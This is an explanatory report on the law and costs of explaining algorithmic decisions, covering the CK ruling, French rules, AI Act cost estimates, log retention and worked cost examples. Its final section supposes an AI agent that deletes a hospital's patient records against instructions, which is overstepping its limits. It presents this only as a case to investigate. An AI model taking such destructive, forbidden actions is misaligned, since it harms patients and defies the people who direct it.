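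For the same reason, it isn't enough to hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. CK might in principle have received all the information and still not known why she had been refused. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion closely matches a contrastive reason. Suppose the toy lender refuses an applicant who has only a clean payment record. It could write: "We considered whether you had a guarantor, a steady income and a clean payment record. Either a guarantor or a steady income would have changed the decision." The applicant learns which data counted and what to dispute. The lender can also produce such letters with fairly little computation, because small sets of changes are quick to search.

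Some post hoc methods might not satisfy the words "actually applied", because a company that sent CK an approximation such as LIME's could be explaining a procedure it hadn't used. A contrastive reason carries less of this risk, because the company can run the real model on the changed data and confirm that the result changes. The Court did not discuss particular methods, so this is an inference from its reasoning.

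It also left open whether a short, readable scorecard would be enough. It objected to complex formulas, and a points table with the applicant's own points marked on it is much easier to follow. A lender would still be wise to add a sentence on what would have changed the result.

### When the explanation is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if giving it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow this general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The authority or court can order the company to disclose all, some or none of the disputed details, but the individual must still receive some information.

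The company therefore has to argue for secrecy case by case, which adds to its costs. It may need lawyers, an expert and a redacted version of the explanation. The secret is fairly safe during this process, since staff of data protection authorities have a duty of confidentiality.

A company can often avoid the argument by choosing an explanation that reveals less. Telling one applicant that a guarantor would have changed the result reveals much less than disclosing the formula, although a competitor could learn more by collecting enough of these explanations.

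CK's case also shows that a poor explanation can lead to long and expensive litigation. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in October 2019 and the EU judgment in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. No figure is available for the legal costs, but they must have been far higher than the value of a €10-a-month phone contract.

### France requires both kinds

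French law sets separate rules for public bodies. All but the smallest must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, which is a global explanation. People who receive such a decision can also ask for a local explanation. The public body must then tell them how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, which parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it carried out.

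This list requires more than the EU ruling because it includes the weights. An official who uses a points system to allocate nursery places, for example, can easily comply by copying out the points for one family, but complying would be very hard with a large neural network.

The French Constitutional Council confirmed in 2018 that the duty to explain can restrict the choice of model. Public bodies must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm handled a person's case, so they can't base a decision entirely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and approval. A duty to give local explanations can therefore reduce accuracy, though this loss more often comes from requiring the whole model to be readable.

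### What the European Commission expected compliance to cost

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

A supporting study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, gives a more detailed breakdown for a system of the same price:

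| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

Documentation and information for users together cost €8,017, or 27% of the total. This is probably the closest figure there is to an official price for a global explanation. A lender with 60,000 applicants per model version would pay about 13 cents per applicant.

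The total is much higher than the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission counted human oversight separately, and it appears to have left out work that companies would do anyway. A bank that already documents its credit models for financial regulators would have less to add than a start-up with no documentation.

Critics thought the real costs would be far higher. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also calculated that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

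Most of the €400,000 is for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. The supporting study had estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on that study, replied that many companies already have such a system. They added that the estimate of €29,277 assumes a company does none of the required work already, and that only a minority of AI systems would be high-risk.

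The €31 billion estimate applies a worst-case figure too widely, as its critics said. Mueller's figure for a single business is easier to defend, because a small company that has never sold a regulated product may well have to create its procedures from nothing. But a quality management system covers far more than explanation, so most of its cost would remain if the duty to explain disappeared.

All these figures are forecasts based on assumptions about how long each task takes. At €50 an hour, €4,390 pays for 88 hours, or a little over two weeks of one person's time. That might be enough for a simple scorecard, but it seems low for a system with several models and outside suppliers, especially if the provider has to reconstruct how it chose its training data.

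Nobody can check the forecasts against real compliance costs yet, because the duties haven't started. In the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden had been heavier than expected, and blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The original estimates for the work itself may still be right, but companies can also face costs that those estimates left out, such as preparing for rules whose details are still missing.

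The new regulation should also reduce some costs. Small and medium-sized companies can submit simplified technical documentation, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amendments extend this option to somewhat larger companies.

For a designer, the biggest gap in the 2021 estimates is the cost of individual explanations under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner confirm that the Commission's proposal had no equivalent right and that the European Parliament added it later, so the estimates couldn't have covered it. In the earlier example, only 1% of refused applicants asked for an explanation, but answering those 200 requests at half an hour each would cost €5,000 at €50 an hour. That is more than the official estimate for all the documentation and record-keeping.

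### What organisations report doing

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, discussed explanation with companies for its *Project ExplAIn interim report* (2019). The companies were generally confident that they could technically explain their systems' decisions. They gave cost and resources as the main reason for not doing so, and also worried about revealing commercial secrets and about people gaming their systems.

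This is useful evidence of what concerned companies, but not of how much they paid. The companies were talking to a regulator that was about to write guidance for them, so they had a reason to emphasise the expense. Their confidence also predates the widespread use of large language models, which are much harder to explain than most of the systems companies used in 2019.

Organisations seem to produce many explanations for their own staff. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Most of the explanation methods these organisations used helped engineers find faults in their models, and few explanations reached the people the models affected. An engineer can interpret a rough list of scores and knows when to distrust it, so explanations for engineers need less checking and rewriting than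 letters to customers.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a newer survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 118 firms, of which 75% were using AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% had some method for explaining it. The most common methods were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%. Feature importance is usually a global explanation, while Shapley values can be global or local.

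Only 34% of the firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it partly. The main reason for not fully understanding it was that they had bought models from other companies. A firm can therefore have software that produces explanations and still not understand the model behind them.

The survey shows which methods firms have, but not how often they use them or whether any customer has seen the results. The firms described their own practice to their regulators, which probably encouraged flattering answers. Finance has also long had rules for checking models, so the 81% is likely higher than the share in most other industries.

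### How long to keep decision logs

An organisation that explains decisions later, on request, needs to know what its model received and produced at the time. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers will also have to keep technical documentation available for ten years after a system goes on the market. In the United States, for 25 months after notifying a consumer of a decision, lenders have to keep the application, the information they used and the reasons they gave.

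Even for the longer periods, the storage itself often costs very little. The table is based on the assumptions that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and that the organisation keeps everything for six months.

| System | Size of each record | Stored after six months | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, 60,000 decisions a year | 1 kilobyte | 30 megabytes | Under one cent |
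| Payment fraud detector, 10 million decisions a day | 1 kilobyte | 1.8 terabytes | $37 |
| Chatbot, 1 million conversations a day, text only | 20 kilobytes | 3.7 terabytes | $73 |
| The same chatbot, with activations from one place in one layer | 70 megabytes | 12.8 petabytes | $256,000 |

One kilobyte can hold twenty inputs, a date, the model version, the output and a few reasons for it. The last row assumes 5,000 tokens per conversation and 14 kilobytes of activations per token, as in one of Google's Gemma 2 models. Keeping the fraud detector's logs for 25 months instead of six would raise its monthly cost to about $150.

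Beaudouin and colleagues described logs as very costly, and that is true for systems such as autonomous vehicles, which produce huge amounts of camera data. A lender will pay very little for storage and much more for staff to secure the records, control access to them and delete them on time.

The owner of a chatbot doesn't need to store the activations either. It can keep the text and rerun the same model on it when someone needs an explanation. This works only if the owner also keeps the old model version able to run, along with any documents or search results the model used. A lender likewise has to record what a credit bureau reported on the day of the decision, because the bureau may later correct the entry.

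### Deleting data that someone may need later

Under the GDPR, an organisation can't keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, and the Act allows data protection law to set a different period. An organisation can refuse a request to delete records that it has a legal duty to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. But it can't keep every applicant's file forever just because an applicant might complain.

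A short retention period reduces the harm if someone steals the records, but it can also defeat the purpose of keeping them. An applicant who first learns of a possible error eight months after being refused a loan may find that the lender deleted the log after six months.

As a compromise, the lender could generate an explanation at the time of each decision, keep the explanation and delete the inputs. It would then store less personal data and could still answer a late request. However, it would have to compute an explanation for everyone, including the many people who will never ask. Without the inputs, nobody could check the explanation afterwards. That is a serious drawback, given that the information CK received didn't match the assessment the phone company had used.

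The lender can also replace names with codes and let only a few employees match the codes to the names. This lowers the risk of misuse and keeps the inputs available for checking. The records are still personal data, though, so the lender has to delete them eventually.

Checking one person's explanation can also require records about other people. The Vienna expert wanted a year of scores so that CK could see whether the company had treated her consistently. Under the EU ruling, a company that objects to showing her such data must give them to the authority or court instead. It can do that only if it has kept the records of other customers, most of whom have never asked for an explanation and might prefer to have their data deleted.

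## Choosing global, local or both for a given deployment

The law settles some cases, such as credit refusals in the United States, but many organisations can still choose how much to explain and to whom. Doshi-Velez et al. and Beaudouin et al. both recommend requiring an explanation only where its benefits exceed its costs. This rule is hard to apply because most of the benefits have no price and often go to people other than those who pay for the explanation. A formula for the yearly cost at least gives organisations a figure to weigh the benefits against.

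### When an explanation is worth its cost

Doshi-Velez and colleagues illustrate the rule with a smart toaster. If every toaster had to explain why it had stopped toasting, a manufacturer might drop the smart feature because the engineering was too hard or it feared legal trouble. But for a loan approval system, society might accept some expense and slightly lower accuracy to check that the system doesn't discriminate.

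On one account, people usually owe an explanation when their decision affects someone else, knowing about a mistake would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect one. A casino has no claim to hear why a gambler bet on a winning number, because it couldn't recover the money and knowing the gambler's strategy wouldn't help it next time. No condition is decisive alone, so a serious injury can justify an explanation on weak suspicion, and a minor harm can justify one if the suspicion is strong.

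Beaudouin and colleagues argue that greater possible harm justifies a more expensive explanation. Finding out why Netflix recommended a series justifies little expense, while investigating a serious accident justifies a lot. They also name four factors for a designer to examine: audience, impact, regulation and operation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers and auditors mostly need global explanations, whereas the people who use a system's outputs, and those affected by them, mostly need local ones. The last column of the table draws on that distinction, and the rest of it is inference.

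| Factor | Questions to ask | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who will read the explanation? How expert are they, and how much time do they have? | Global for auditors and developers, local for customers and front-line staff |
| Impact | What harm could the system do, and how would an explanation help? | Local if the harm lies in single decisions, global if it lies in a pattern |
| Regulation | What do the law and fundamental rights require? | A minimum that the organisation has to meet whatever it costs |
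| Operation | Does the system need explanations to be certified as safe, or for users to trust it? | Global for certification, often local for daily use |

Dhar and colleagues apply their approach to an imaginary hospital with little money for explanations. A model warns a doctor that a heart failure patient is likely to be back in hospital within 30 days. The doctor has to act quickly on one case, so the researchers choose SHAP scores for that patient, shown as a ranked bar chart. They then criticise this choice because it gives the patient no explanation, puts the computing limit ahead of completeness, and produces a chart that wouldn't support an audit. If poorer patients have more past hospital stays, for example, those stays would appear in the chart as a neutral medical fact, and the hospital would need a global check to notice the pattern.

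Some people who decide individual cases also need a global explanation. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, alongside other information. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the court required a warning about whose data the developers had used and about studies that found the score disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. A judge can read such a warning once and apply it to every score.

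### Problems with weighing costs and benefits

Few of the benefits have a market price. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring each one low, medium or high, as they do for costs. These scores are enough to decide the toaster and accident cases, but not a case with one high benefit and four medium costs. If a local explanation costs 10 cents, for example, a designer can sometimes get further by asking whether the average one is worth at least 10 cents to the people it helps.

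The choice also depends on what other evidence is available. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that safety records can justify an automatic landing system for aircraft without an explanation of any landing, and that a lottery's procedure can show that it is fair. But statistics can't establish who was at fault in a particular case, so they are a poor substitute for an explanation when somebody wants compensation.

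A second problem is that the organisation pays while others gain. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) is one of the few papers to measure the organisation's loss. It uses data from an experiment with 176,961 households in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount at random. Zhang compared a neural network that picks which customers should get the discount with the best rule that fits into one sentence with three conditions. The rule is a complete global explanation because the retailer would apply nothing else. It earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the neural network.

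With 10 million customers, that comes to $2.3 million a month. Zhang compares this with a $20 million fine that has a 10% chance of being enforced, an expected penalty of $2 million, and concludes that the firm might choose not to comply. If the firm ran the campaign every month but risked the fine only once a year, complying would cost $27.6 million a year against an expected penalty of $2 million. However, European data protection law probably doesn't require a fully readable policy, so the 23 cents is better understood as the price of having one than as the cost of compliance. A discount is unlikely to count as a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores doesn't rule out a complicated model with a clear explanation of each result.

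Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations shouldn't decide for themselves what to disclose, because a company that cites trade secrets or the risk of gaming may be hiding a poor or biased system. They propose that organisations first disclose error rates and the outcomes for different groups, which don't reveal the formula or how to game it. If the figures look suspicious, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more.

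This proposal also helps with a weakness in the third condition of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which is that people often can't suspect a mistake in an opaque system until they see some explanation. It works less well for lenders, who never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Individual employees can have poor incentives too. *Explainability matters* (2025) uses game theory to describe a doctor who sees a diagnostic system's answer without the reasons for it. A doctor who wrongly overrules the system takes all the blame, while one who wrongly follows it may share the blame with the manufacturer. If following the system halves the blame, a doctor with no other information does better by following it whenever it is right more than one time in three. Such a doctor has little reason to ask for an explanation, even if the patient would benefit from one.

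Rights raise a different objection. In a case about a system that scored teachers in Houston's schools, a US court found that the teachers couldn't exercise their constitutional right to challenge a score without access to things like the equations and source code. That right doesn't disappear if the explanation costs more than the teacher stands to gain. But courts also do some weighing. A court in The Hague applied a proportionality test to a system for predicting social security fraud, and objected that people couldn't challenge its unexplained risk reports.

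Private companies generally owe less explanation than public bodies. As Beaudouin and colleagues observe, a grocer doesn't have to explain why it no longer stocks a brand of crisps. The net-benefit rule therefore works best for explanations beyond the legal minimum. When the law requires an explanation, cost can affect which method an organisation uses, but not whether it explains.

### What economic models add

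Economists have modelled what happens when the law makes companies explain. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, imagine two competing firms and a policy-maker who decides how fully they must explain their AI's decisions. A customer's gain from a firm is roughly

gain = value of its quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × misfit

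Here ξ runs from 0 for no explanation to 1 for a full one. Misfit is how poorly the firm's way of explaining suits the customer, and t is how much misfit matters.

In this model, requiring firms to explain generally leaves society at least as well off as making explanation optional. But requiring full explanations can hurt everyone. When ξ is 1, the last term vanishes, so customers no longer have a reason to prefer one firm's explanations. The firms then compete harder on price, and under some conditions both lose money and leave the market.

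Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations cost nothing to produce and don't reduce accuracy, so their result doesn't depend on the costs discussed so far. It does depend on customers choosing between firms partly by the explanations they offer. That might happen with a subscription service, but a loan applicant usually sees the explanation only after the lender has refused.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines the choice regulators face between restricting lenders to simple, readable models and allowing complex ones while checking a short global summary of each. It proves that restricting lenders to simple models can be best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want.

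The test used credit bureau data and a lender's model with more than 500 inputs, built on data from over 200,000 borrowers. The regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants.

| What the regulator allows | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a simple model | About 3.5 points |
| A complex model, checked with a general summary | 0.9 points |
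| A complex model, checked with a summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment much less accurately. A partial global explanation can therefore do more for fairness than a complete one, provided the regulator knows what to look for. A targeted summary will probably miss a problem nobody has thought of.

### The cost of a year's explanations

The earlier formula covered one model version. For a whole year, it becomes

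C = uF + Nrm + Ns

- u is the number of model updates in the year, and F is the cost of one global explanation.
- N is the number of decisions, and r is the share of them that get a local explanation.
- m is the cost of one local explanation, including labour.
- s is the cost of logging one decision.

Software for local explanations also has a fixed cost, which a designer can add as a lump sum. The designer still needs to estimate or score lost accuracy and lost secrecy separately.

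| Policy | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | uF | Individuals may not learn why they got their result |
| Global, plus local on request | uF + Nrm + Ns | People who don't suspect a mistake won't ask |
| Local for every output | Nm, plus Ns if the organisation keeps logs | Many explanations go unread |
| Local for selected cases | Nrm + Ns | The selection rule can miss the cases that matter |

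Explanation on request saves money because r is usually small, but r can be small because people don't know an algorithm was used and so can't ask about it. French law addresses this by requiring public bodies to say at the outset that they used one. Beaudouin and colleagues report that the decision is void if they don't.

Explaining only selected cases also has some support as a legal standard. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require explanations for a proportion of cases or in certain contexts, which would let a system use more complicated logic for the few cases that need it.

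The four deployments that follow use invented but plausible figures. Staff cost €50 an hour unless stated otherwise.

### A lender with a tree model

Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year, refuses 200,000 and updates its model twice. Each global explanation costs €8,000, close to the 2021 estimate for documentation and user information under the EU's AI Act. Logging costs half a cent per decision, mostly for staff to protect and delete the records. Writing an explanation by hand takes an employee half an hour and costs €25. Alternatively, the lender can pay €30,000 a year for software that takes the reasons from the tree, plus 5 cents per explanation for spot checks and follow-up questions.

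| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Global only, without logs | €16,000 |
| Global, plus handwritten reasons for the 1% of refused applicants who ask | €71,000 |
| Global, plus automatic reasons for every refusal | €61,000 |
| Global, plus automatic reasons for every decision | €101,000 |

The lender should explain every refusal automatically. This costs €45,000 more than the global explanation alone, or about 23 cents per refusal, which is worth paying if one explanation in a thousand lets an applicant correct a mistake worth €225. Explaining approvals as well would cost another €40,000, and few successful applicants would want to know why they were approved.

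The choice in this case depends on how much labour each explanation takes. With fewer than 1,600 requests a year, answering by hand would cost less than the software. If staff had to spend five minutes checking each automatic letter, costs would rise by more than €800,000, and explaining only on request would be much cheaper. An American lender would still have to tell every refused applicant about the right to ask for an explanation.

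A bad letter can also harm the applicant. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that people who see an explanation but not the model may misread it and act against their own interests. Suppose the toy lender refuses someone with no guarantor, no steady income and no clean payment record, and gives the lack of income as the main reason. The applicant finds a job and applies again, but the lender refuses again because of the payment record. A better letter would say that the applicant needs either a guarantor or both a steady income and a clean payment record. The software could produce this letter at almost no extra cost.

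### A résumé screen run through a paid language model

An employer pays a supplier one cent each time a language model assesses a résumé, so screening 100,000 résumés a year costs €1,000. At the default 500 calls per explanation, SHAP costs €5 per résumé, and explaining all of them would cost €500,000. LIME, at 5,000 calls per explanation, would cost €5 million. Sarkar warns that when suppliers charge by the amount of computing, an organisation may be unable to afford even explanations that are worth their cost.

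A global audit is far cheaper. Suppose the supplier updates the model four times a year. After each update, the employer runs five versions of each of 2,000 résumés through the model, changing details such as the name, and an analyst spends 80 hours on the results. Each audit costs €100 in model calls and €4,000 in labour, so the four audits cost €16,400 a year.

The audit can also find problems that local explanations would miss. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon developed a screening system that systematically disadvantaged women. A rejected woman could have received a plausible explanation without learning of the pattern. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in American employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require an explanation from the employer.

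The employer could add local explanations on request. If 1,000 people ask, and each answer takes €5 of model calls and 15 minutes of staff time, this adds €17,500. With logging at one cent per résumé, the total is €34,900. This option looks like the best choice, although an employer that promises explanations for a year needs a contract that keeps each model version running for that long.

The choice in this case depends on the price of a call multiplied by the number of calls per explanation. If the price fell to a hundredth of a cent per call, SHAP scores for everyone would cost €5,000, and staff time would become the main expense. Changing the design could also reverse the choice. Suppose the language model only extracted named facts, such as a driving licence or years of experience, and a scorecard ranked the applicants. Local explanations would then need no extra calls, though somebody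 would have to check the extracted facts.

### A film recommender

A streaming service makes a billion recommendations a year. A page explaining in general how it chooses films costs €5,000 and stays accurate when the service retrains its model, so one version a year is enough. Labelling a recommendation with a reason, such as "because you watched" another film, costs a hundredth of a cent, or €100,000 a year if every recommendation is labelled.

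The time viewers spend reading the labels could be worth more than the labels cost. At one second per label, they would spend about 278,000 hours in total, worth €278,000 even at €1 an hour. The possible benefit is small. If the service shows a label only when a viewer taps for it, and viewers tap once per thousand recommendations, the labels cost €100. The service already keeps viewing histories, so it needs no extra logs. The general page with labels on request is the sensible choice.

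The deciding factor in this case is the huge number of outputs, each with very little at stake. The service might still put labels everywhere if they made people watch more. More watching wouldn't prove that viewers benefit, since players in the lemonade stand experiment offered more money for advice that came with an explanation, even though the advice was no better.

Greater potential harm could justify spending more on explanations. If the same system recommended dieting videos to teenagers, the danger would come from the pattern over many weeks, so a global audit would be more useful than a label on each video. Sarkar expects general models to serve in both high-stakes and low-stakes roles, so an organisation should choose global explanations, local explanations or both for each use of a model separately.

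### One serious act by an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files or sending messages. Suppose a company's agent takes 50 million actions a year, and one of them deletes a hospital's patient records against instructions. The deletion meets all three conditions for owing an explanation, because it harmed others, knowing its cause could prevent a repeat, and something has clearly gone wrong.

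The company has logged the text of every action at a hundredth of a cent each, or €5,000 a year. Its investigators trace 200 of the model's outputs at two hours each and spend another 600 hours on interviews, tests and a report. At €100 an hour for specialists, the investigation costs €100,000. This is by far the most expensive local explanation in these examples, but spread over all the agent's actions, it costs a fifth of a cent each.

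If the findings lower the chance of a repeat by five percentage points, and a repeat would cost €10 million, the investigation is worth €500,000. It is worth that much because the possible harm is so large. If the findings lowered the chance by only half a point, the investigation would be worth €50,000, which is less than it would cost, at least before counting what the hospital and its patients are owed. Without the log, the company might be unable to explain the act however much it spent.

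The calculation assumes that the investigators already have tools for tracing the model's internal features, as they might for an open model. If the company had to build them for €2 million, it would need five such investigations per model version to recover the money, since each brings a net gain of €400,000. The company would do better to read the log and rerun the agent with slightly different instructions first, which may be enough to find the cause.

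The choice would also change if serious acts became common. A thousand full investigations a year would cost €100 million, so the company would have to choose which acts to investigate. If many of the acts had the same cause, a global explanation of when the agent ignores its instructions could replace hundreds of separate investigations.
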